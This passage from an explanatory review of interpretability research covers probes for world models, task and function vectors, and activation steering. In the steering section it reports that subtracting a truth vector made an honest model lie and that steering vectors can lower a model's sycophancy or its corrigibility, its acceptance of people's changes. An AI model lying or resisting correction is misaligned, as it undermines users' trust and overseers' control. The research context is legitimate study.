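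| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Non-linear probes were hardly better than linear ones. Accuracy improved over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Prompting the model for the location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions noticeably worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole groups because a model could score well without a map. Suppose it has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe can then predict latitude as

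latitude ≈ Σ_c (1 if the place is in country c, otherwise 0) × (average latitude of country c)

The probe puts every French place in the middle of France and every Kenyan place in the middle of Kenya, which is quite accurate on a world scale. But the probe learned where the countries are from the labels and stores this in its own weights, while the model represents only which country each place is in.

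A probe of this kind has no weight for a country that was missing from its training data. Holding out a country more than doubled the error, but the error stayed far below what would be expected by chance. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that features for larger or overlapping regions could produce the same result. The timeline results look better, since holding out a century hardly worsened the predictions, but most of the held-out centuries lie between two that the probe was trained on.

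They also found individual neurons whose activation tracks location or date, and used simple interventions to test whether these neurons affect the model's output. They consider maps and timelines ingredients of a world model, but don't claim to have found a full one.

### How much of the map is in the words?

Text about places in the same region tends to use the same words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, argues that this could explain much of what probes find. He repeated the analysis on the same places and people with *static word embeddings*, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of regression to the averages, without passing the names through a neural network.

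Static embeddings predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Some of the associations behind these results are easy to recognise. For example, the vectors for place names further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those further west are closer to the vectors for "ucla" and "purdue".

The language models did considerably better, but averaged word vectors are at a disadvantage because they can't tell which of several places called Springfield a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried *entity vectors*, which give each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. The table covers the places and people that have entity vectors.

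| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

By R², the entity vectors match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on dates. Barenholtz notes that the comparison favors the entity vectors because they start with the right entity, which a language model has to work out from the name, and because they come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place data. Despite the similar R² on places, Pythia's median error there is less than half that of the entity vectors.

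Barenholtz also argues that the language models' advantage comes mostly from sorting items into the right country or century. Always guessing the average position of the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and always guessing the average year of the correct century gives 1.00 for year of death. Within a country or century, the order of Llama-2's predictions correlates only weakly with the true order (0.35 for latitude, 0.23 for longitude and 0.12 for dates).

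However, a real but imprecise timeline would give much the same result. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while normally distributed errors with a median size of 84 years have a standard deviation of about 125. If the errors were random, estimated and actual death dates within a century would have a correlation of only about 0.2. Almost all the variation in the data is between groups, so any large gain in R² has to come from placing the groups more accurately, whatever the model represents.

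Another of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that Llama-2 represents more than country membership. He removed everything in its activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with latitude, up from 0.35 for the original probe. The correlation was still 0.46 after he also removed what the word vectors could predict. The activations therefore contain finer geographical information than the original probe used, and the word vectors explain only part of it. Some of this information could still be membership of smaller groups, such as states or provinces.

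When he held out continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average of the held-out places. This is a very hard test, since a probe trained without any places in the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training data. Holding out periods of history was more informative. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for the word vectors and the entity vectors. The entity vectors had nearly matched Llama-2 on a random split, but they failed on unfamiliar periods, while Llama-2 kept a small part of its accuracy.

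Barenholtz proposes that researchers who base claims on probes also report results for static embeddings of the same items, and describe both the size and the kind of any advantage the model has. The model might sort items into the same groups more accurately, or it might have a structure that word associations don't provide. To tell these apart, he recommends test items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names suggest, and groups that are entirely absent from training. He doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. The comparison resembles Garg's floors for truth probes, except that static embeddings include associations from a large body of text. It doesn't apply to evidence from interventions, such as the edited Othello boards.

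### What should count as a world model?

Some of this disagreement is about the term itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, propose a definition that researchers can test. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the data into activations. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

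g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world that a person can understand. In Othello, w is the game, α(w) is the list of moves and φ(w) is the contents of the 64 squares. In practice, the equation only has to hold approximately.

This alone would admit many trivial cases, so they add further conditions:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. The Othello board passes, because captures make it a non-linear function of the moves.
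- It is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output. A network trained to classify the sentiment of reviews will naturally represent sentiment.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, so that editing it has a predictable effect.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs. The beakers and chests are an example, as nobody has shown that the same representation works outside those texts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most one can hope for in a general-purpose system.

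They say that more work is needed to show that the geographical representations are learned, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map. Barenholtz found that the average of Llama-2's own input vectors for a name's tokens predicts latitude with an R² of 0.53 and longitude with an R² of 0.60, compared with 0.88 for both in a later layer. The layers in between evidently add a lot. They may be computing a position, or they may only be identifying the place and retrieving its associations.

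The definition deliberately doesn't require a network to simulate what would happen if the state changed, or to behave well, though people often expect both of a world model. Perfect behaviour also isn't enough to meet the definition, since a program could play noughts and crosses flawlessly from a lookup table without representing the board.

### A readable state and an incoherent model

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether a model's outputs are consistent with any single underlying world. If two sequences of moves lead to the same Othello board, the model should treat the same continuations as legal after both. If they lead to different boards, it should identify the continuations that are legal on one but not the other. Another test replaces some of the model's moves with other legal ones and checks whether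 it can still continue legally.

The Othello model trained on random games played almost perfectly despite the detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Yet in the original study, a model trained on championship games had seemed to represent the board reasonably well. Its top move was legal about 95% of the time, and a non-linear probe read about 91% of the squares correctly. So a model can have a mostly readable board state and still fail when the game becomes unusual. At 91% accuracy per square, the probe misreads about six of the 64 squares, enough to make many legal moves look illegal and vice versa. High accuracy on individual facts can overstate how accurately the whole state is represented, as it did with the beakers.

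The difference between the two models also limits what we can conclude about language models from Othello, because human writing is presumably more like expert play than random play. Random play reaches many different positions, so a model has to apply the rules to predict legal moves. Expert play is more repetitive, so a model can predict many moves by learning which ones usually follow which. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in models trained on navigation.

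They also gave large language models logic puzzles about who sits where. Most of the models could solve a puzzle when the clues fully determined the seating. But none scored above 40% on the test of whether a model treats different descriptions of the same situation alike, or above 0.60 on the test of how well it distinguishes different situations. These results show that a model can answer correctly and still behave incoherently. They don't show what the models represented internally, because the study didn't include probes of their activations.

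A network could satisfy the 2025 definition and still fail these tests, for example if it has a causal representation of the state but also relies on shortcuts that sometimes override it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves mention evidence of brittle heuristics in the Othello model. A lookup table could pass these tests by behaving coherently, even though it doesn't represent anything.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test that falls between probing and checking the outputs. It repeatedly trains a model on small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world model, then examines how the model extrapolates. For example, one could teach an Othello model a new property of the board from a few games. If the model organised what it learned around the board, it should give the same answer for two move orders that reach the same position. For a model trained on planetary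 orbits, the test is whether it tends to extrapolate in line with Newton's laws.

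## Do language models represent the task they are performing?

A prompt can show a task through examples without stating it. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will probably continue with "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A prompt with a few examples is *few-shot*, and one without any is *zero-shot*. The model's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so whatever it picks up from the examples has to be in its activations.

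At the final colon, the model could compare "fast" with each example separately, without computing a general rule. Or it could condense the examples into something like "give the opposite" and apply that to "fast". In the second case, some vector should be able to replace the examples in another prompt.

### A vector in place of the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by moving an activation from one run to another. For the task of giving opposites, their procedure works like this:

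1. Run the model on examples followed by a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →".
2. Save the activation at the last arrow in some layer L. This is the *task vector*.
3. Run the model on "fast →" alone, and at layer L overwrite the arrow's activation with the task vector.
4. Check whether the model answers "slow".

The dummy query ensures that the vector can't contain the answer for "fast". Overwriting the arrow's activation also deletes any information about "fast" already stored there, so the later layers have to get the word from its own position, and the vector supplies only the rule.

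Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on a separate set of queries, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model. They used 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models: three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. With the task vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy. With neither examples nor vector, they answered only 10 to 20% of the queries correctly. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B, in percent:

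| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Next letter | 31 | 100 | 94 |
| Previous letter | 5 | 34 | 50 |
| Last item of a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| Opposites | 19 | 74 | 80 |
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 15 | 79 | 87 |

The vector clearly failed in some cases, which the averages don't show. In the smallest Pythia model, for example, accuracy at translating English into Spanish was 76% with examples and 26% with the vector.

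To test whether a model also relies on the vector when it has examples, Hendel and colleagues gave it examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. With examples of the past tense ("go → went") and the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, so this is good evidence that the model uses the task information at the point where the vector was inserted.

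### Which attention heads carry the task?

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) independently found much the same thing in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They first averaged the activations at the last token of many prompts about opposites and added the average to a zero-shot prompt, which made GPT-J produce the right opposite 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads responsible, since only attention heads can bring information from the examples to the last token.

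They first took prompts that demonstrate a task t and averaged each head's output at the last token. Write m_t(a) for this average for head a. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", which no longer demonstrate the task. In each run they replaced one head's output with m_t(a) and measured the *causal indirect effect*:

CIE(a) = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, with head a's output set to m_t(a)) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

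Averaging this over prompts and tasks gave a ranking of the heads. From the 448 heads in GPT-J they kept the top ten, and from the much larger Llama 2 70B the top hundred. If A is the set of selected heads, the *function vector* for task t is

v_t = Σ m_t(a), summed over all heads a in A

Every task uses the same heads, and only the heads' average outputs differ. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Hu and colleagues instead use a weighted sum of head outputs and learn the weights by gradient descent.

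Todd and colleagues tested a function vector by adding it to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
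| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. GPT-J did much better when given shuffled examples along with the vector, probably because even shuffled examples show what kind of answer to give.

The vectors also worked in text very different from the original prompts. After "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J never produced the opposite of x without the vector for opposites, but did so 61.1% of the time with it. With the vector, it gave an opposite 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for".

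The function vector for opposites must trigger a computation in the later layers, rather than act as a fixed offset like the one between "king" and "queen". If adding v to "hot" gave "cold", and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then 2v would have to be zero. Consistent with this, the vector's effect drops sharply when it is added late in the network. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program, which makes the program run code stored elsewhere.

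### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors behave like directions, it should be possible to combine them. Suppose that the input is a list of countries. One task is to copy the first country, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues used the vectors for these three tasks to build one for a fourth, naming the capital of the last country:

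v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

They compared the composed vector with one extracted from examples of the combined task. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent, this time on all queries.

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Company that makes the product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
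| Capitalise the word | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Opposite | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 |

The composed vector did better than the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks Todd and colleagues tried, and better than prompting with examples on three. They suggest that choosing an item and transforming it may be separate mechanisms, each of which the vectors can trigger. However, composition does not work reliably. GPT-J can evidently put the last word of a list into the plural, since it got 90% right with examples, but the composed vector mostly failed to make it do so.

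### How this evidence differs from a truth probe

A task vector or function vector requires no classifier, and researchers judge it by whether inserting it makes the model perform the task. Success is therefore causal evidence, whereas a truth probe's accuracy must be followed by a separate experiment to show that the direction it finds affects the model's behaviour. As with the edited Othello boards, success is also hard to achieve by accident, because the model has to give a different correct answer for every query.

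However, a vector that works may contain a lot besides the task. Suppose that the activation at the last token is a sum of three parts, one for the task (τ), one for the format of the prompt (φ) and one for the query (q):

h = τ + φ + q

A task vector is a single activation, so it contains both φ and the q of its dummy query. For a function vector, averaging over many queries replaces q with a constant, but φ is the same in every prompt, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The shuffled prompts don't remove φ, because they help select the heads that matter for the task, and the function vector then includes everything those heads output. The mean-difference direction for truth doesn't have this problem, because true and false statements share a format, so subtracting one mean from the other cancels φ.

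Todd and colleagues found that with their vector for translating English words into French, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued the whole text in French. They also decoded the vectors into words, and the vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". But vectors rebuilt to match only the top 100 decoded words worked much less well (accuracy on opposites fell from 48.2% to 4.8%), so the original vectors must carry more than a list of likely answers. Some of the extra content may come from the query, since *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that naturally formed task vectors are often weak and mixed with information about the query.

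A probe can also identify the task from an activation that doesn't work as a task vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared the two methods on 14 simple tasks in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. After one full example in the prompt, linear probes could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly every formatting token, including the letter "Q" and the line breaks. But activations from most of these tokens hardly ever made the model perform the task in a zero-shot prompt. Only the colon just before an answer reliably provided a working task vector.

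Probe accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary, so the probes were not just recognising tasks from words such as country names. The other tokens' activations may have failed because Li and colleagues inserted each one at the matching token of the new prompt, which was the wrong place to affect the answer. When they moved activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, some of the ability returned. So these tokens carry some usable task information, though much less than the probes' near-perfect accuracy would suggest.

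### Tasks that don't fit into one vector

Hendel and colleagues warned that more complex tasks might need more than one vector, and later studies found several that do. Li and colleagues tested 14 tasks, two of which required the model to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three items. The models improved with more examples, but even with 32, the task vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. Counting may require tracking intermediate results that aren't stored in a single activation.

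They also combined different tasks in one prompt, such as giving the opposite of one word and then the capital of a country. The vector from the colon produced the first answer but not the later ones. Task vectors for the later parts formed at the commas just before those parts, but they didn't fully restore the later answers on their own. When the parts were all the same task, one vector sometimes worked for the whole answer. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 tasks and likewise found that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each for a subtask.

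A single vector can also fail to represent a task whose answers are only one token long. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, combined tasks with their inverses, such as turning small letters into capitals and capitals into small letters in the same prompt. The table gives Llama-7B's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Vector, both ways | Examples, both ways |
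|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters and capitals | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 35 | 54 |

With the vector for switching case, the model produced the right letter but did not reliably choose the right case. The vector for opposites was an exception, scoring 73% compared with 83% for examples, even though that task also works in both directions.

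Dong and colleagues explain this by proposing that a task vector acts like a single example, made from a weighted sum of the real ones. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* supports the part about the sum. It finds that each example contributes a small task signal, that these signals roughly add up, and that clearer examples count for more. In a simplified transformer, learning from a single example amounts to multiplying the input by a matrix of rank one, W = abᵀ. Suppose such a matrix maps x to y and y back to x. Then

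y = a(b·x) and x = a(b·y)

Both x and y are multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives x = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks W can perform are copying (y = x) and reversing the sign (y = −x). Dong and colleagues compare opposites to sign reversal.

The failures on two-way tasks are convincing, but this explanation of them would also rule out a task that the model can do. A rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector a, so it couldn't map 26 lowercase letters to 26 different capitals either. Llama-7B does this with 91% accuracy with a task vector. If the vector only selects a computation that the model already has, there is a simpler explanation. The model has one computation for capitalising and another for the reverse, and an average of the two doesn't indicate which to use for a given letter. This problem doesn't arise with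 opposites, because the same rule works in both directions.

### The same task in another format

If averaging over prompts preserves information about their format, function vectors for the same task should differ between formats. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven tasks, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals, on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They used open-ended questions in English and in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that function vectors grouped by task in open-ended prompts but formed a single group across all tasks in multiple-choice prompts.

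Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a task in the same way in every format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked whether pairs about the same task were more similar, whatever their format. They summed the outputs of the heads that scored highest and called the result a *concept vector*. The top five heads for concept vectors and the top five for function vectors did not overlap in any of the four models.

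They compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mix examples of opposites with examples of French translation. Given the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally tends to answer with the French word. The table shows which token's probability rose by the most percentage points when they added a vector for opposites.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
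| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

A near-zero cosine was weak evidence that truth probes differed, but here the model's behaviour confirms the difference. This dependence on format isn't necessarily a defect. A vector that determines the next token has to be different for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a letter in brackets. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors carried over to 20 other templates, but those templates changed only the wording and punctuation around the examples, and the answer was still the same word.

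Concept vectors are closer to what people usually mean by a task representation, but they influence the model less. They had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts and could only strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrated. Opiełka and colleagues ranked heads by causal effect and again found the function-vector heads, not the concept-vector heads, even when they patched activations from one format into another. The heads that represent the task most consistently are therefore not the ones that contribute most to performing it.

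### Instructions and examples

People give chatbots instructions more often than examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". To rank the heads, they replaced the shuffled examples with text that doesn't describe the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks. The vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

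Instructions and examples mostly relied on different heads. The top 20 heads for each had four in common in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but greater than chance. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two ways of prompting don't produce a common task representation, at least not one that function vectors can detect. They expect this to make it harder to monitor which task a model is performing, since a vector extracted from examples may not match what the model computes from an instruction.

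Instruction vectors also depended on post-training, whereas Davidson and colleagues could easily extract example-based vectors from base models. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a model from every stage of training, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, but hardly changed in the final reinforcement learning stage. Davidson and colleagues then inserted instruction vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose almost to the post-trained level in three base models, but the Llama 3.2 base models gained little or nothing. Those three models could evidently perform the tasks once they had the right vector, so post-training may mainly have improved their ability to form it from an instruction.

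## Can a readable concept be used to control what a model says?

Function vectors can make a model perform a task that its prompt doesn't mention. Similarly, if a probe can detect from the activations that an answer is false, pushing the activations towards "true" while the model writes might make its answers more accurate. Researchers have tried steering models this way since 2023, for truthfulness, sentiment, sycophancy and other attributes, and it often works on average. But a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its direction will steer, and some directions that detect a concept almost perfectly push the model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

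### Shifting the attention heads that predict truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled pairs of a question and an answer. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), changes the outputs of individual attention heads:

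1. Run the model on each question followed by one of its answers, and save every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a separate linear probe on each head and rank the heads by accuracy on held-out pairs. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the top K heads. For each one, compute the mean-difference direction θ from false to true answers, and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.
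4. While the model writes a new answer, add ασθ to the output of each selected head at every token.

After trying many combinations, Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and a strength α of 15 to 20. One model classified each answer as true or not, another classified it as informative or not, and the main score is the product of the true and informative rates. The table gives percentages before and after the intervention. The informative rates are calculated from the main score and the true rate. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

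| Model | True | Informative | True × informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 97 → 94 | 30.5 → 42.3 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 32.5 → 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 51.5 → 74.0 |

The loss of helpfulness is clearest for Vicuna. As α increased, models more often answered "I have no comment", which counts as true but not informative, so the combined score first rose and then fell. ITI also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The typical (geometric mean) probability that Vicuna assigned to the next token fell by about half.

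These results are from 2023, on early models that did badly on TruthfulQA, and even then a simpler method worked better. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting example answers in LLaMA's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, against 43.5% for ITI and 51.4% for both together. ITI led LLaMA to write more true answers, but in this comparison it barely improved the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version (25.7% to 25.9%), which tests whether the model ranks true answers above false ones. Because the questions target misconceptions, part of the gain could come from making the model generally more cautious or more inclined to contradict. But that would not easily explain the smaller gains on multiple-choice versions of other datasets, such as a rise from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google.

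Li and colleagues also compared directions, and found that random directions gave a combined score of 31.2%, the direction from contrast-consistent search 33.4%, the probe's own weights 34.8% and the mean difference 42.3%. Marks and Tegmark found the same advantage for the mean difference, but the length of the added vector may have contributed to their result. Length can't explain the advantage Li and colleagues found, because they searched for the best strength separately for each direction.

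### Directions from contrasting prompts

ITI needs labelled answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used contrasting instructions instead. They told the model to respond honestly in one run and dishonestly in another, with the same response text in both, and subtracted the activations. They then took the first principal component of many such differences, the direction along which they vary most, and called it a *reading vector*. Using this vector, they could identify which instruction the model had received with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. Adding the vector to the activations made a model that had been told to lie correctly name the world's highest mountain, and subtracting it made an honest model lie.

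A test on TruthfulQA shows how much success at reading a concept can differ from success at using it for control. Llama 2 Chat had to pick the one true answer from several, and the table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Choice after adding a reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Choice after adding a contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
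| Answer with the highest truth reading | 55.0–58.9 | 49.6–54.2 |

In the 7B model, the answer that a truth direction rated highest was right more than half of the time, but adding a fixed vector raised the model's own accuracy by only about three points. The two methods used directions from different data, so these results don't compare two uses of the same vector. A *contrast vector* worked much better. It is computed separately for each question, as the difference between a run with an instruction to be truthful and a run with an instruction to be untruthful, and it takes over three times as much computation.

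Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a simpler way to get a fixed vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which matches a behaviour. For a preference for immediate rewards, the options might be a small cake now or a larger one later. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and averaged the differences at that letter:

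v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(questionᵢ, matching letter) − a(questionᵢ, other letter)]

Both runs use the same question, so its content cancels. The letters cancel too if "A" is the matching answer about as often as "B". Panickssery and colleagues then added or subtracted v at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours, with 50 held-out questions for each. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the matching answer for four of the behaviours. Corrigibility here means accepting changes that people want to make to the model.

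| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Subtracting the vector reduced all seven behaviours, and adding it increased all except sycophancy, which fell slightly either way. The sycophancy vector did work in free text on the 7B model. Given the opinion that people should eat only dessert, the model called it a great idea when the vector was added. When the vector was subtracted, the model objected that desserts are high in sugar.

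Panickssery and colleagues report that steering had no significant effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But they had cut each question to two options, so guessing would give 0.5. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which a developer would want to do, lowered the probability to 0.57, almost halving the model's margin over guessing. Larger multiples of the vectors visibly degraded the text.

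### The most accurate direction may not steer

Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. They truncated 250 descriptions of situations, had Llama 2 13B Chat continue each one with the direction added and again with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. Logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but its direction had little or no effect on the continuations, while the mean difference direction steered them well.

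Mean-difference directions don't always steer best. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied whether models act on what a user wants, such as feedback rather than just an acknowledgement. The mean-difference direction failed a basic steering check, while the logistic regression direction passed. However, the mean-difference direction came from the layer where probes were most accurate and the logistic regression direction came from a later layer, so the layer may have mattered as much as the method.

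With truth, the choice of training data matters too. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions with their general truth direction and with the local ones, which work on only one kind of statement. For each question, they paired the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed

log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

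The local directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both changes are small. If the right answer was three times as probable as the wrong one, an increase of 0.05 would make it about 3.15 times as probable, and a decrease of 0.07 would make it about 2.8 times as probable. A comparison with random directions would show how much of these effects depends on truth.

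Steering hardly ever turned a wrong answer into a right one. It had almost no effect on questions where the model preferred the wrong answer, and the most effect where the model was already confident and right (+0.10 for local directions, −0.11 for the general one). The effective local directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer without changing that of the right one. The general direction raised both probabilities, but raised the wrong answer's more.

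Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to plain factual questions. This fits the finding that the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction may be a combination of local directions that a probe can use together but the model doesn't. If so, it would be suitable for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

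### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that steering reliably had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. A later summary in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) gives the share of such inputs as 3% to 50%, depending on the model, dataset and layer. Tan and colleagues also found that the vectors for several concepts stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

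Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors with seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly the best. Steering worked better on datasets where the activations for a behaviour and its opposite were well separated, and where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that both properties were statistically significant predictors of reliability.

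The earlier toy example of negation shows why agreement between the differences matters. The direction from false to true was (1,3) for affirmative statements and (1,−3) for negated ones. Averaging the two gives (1,0), whose cosine similarity with each is only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, so the average is far from the direction that would move any single statement from false to true.

Another explanation is that the model is oversensitive to a few directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour responds to small changes in a CAA vector. Tiny changes along a handful of "sharp" directions caused large, erratic shifts that depended on the input. Steering along these directions alone moved the model's behaviour the wrong way on between 53% and 100% of inputs, depending on the experiment. A steering vector that includes a little of a sharp direction will therefore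 have less predictable effects.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

The failures on individual inputs occur mainly with vectors that separate the two classes poorly, but accurate vectors can also fail. Torop and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector for each attention head, much as in ITI, for five concepts (including truthfulness) in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For every combination of model and concept, they found heads whose vector detects the concept well but suppresses it when added. For example, the vector for seeking wealth in one of Qwen's heads had an AUROC of 0.97, but the model favoured wealth-seeking answers less as they added more of it.

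Torop and colleagues searched for the most strongly inverted heads, so their examples show only that such heads exist in all three models. Their repair of ITI is better evidence of how common inverted heads are. They steered one head at a time and looked at the later heads that also detect the concept. If those later heads responded as though the concept were absent, the researchers reversed the sign of the first head's vector. On 90 known vectors, half of them inverted, this check was correct 81% of the time, without generating any text.

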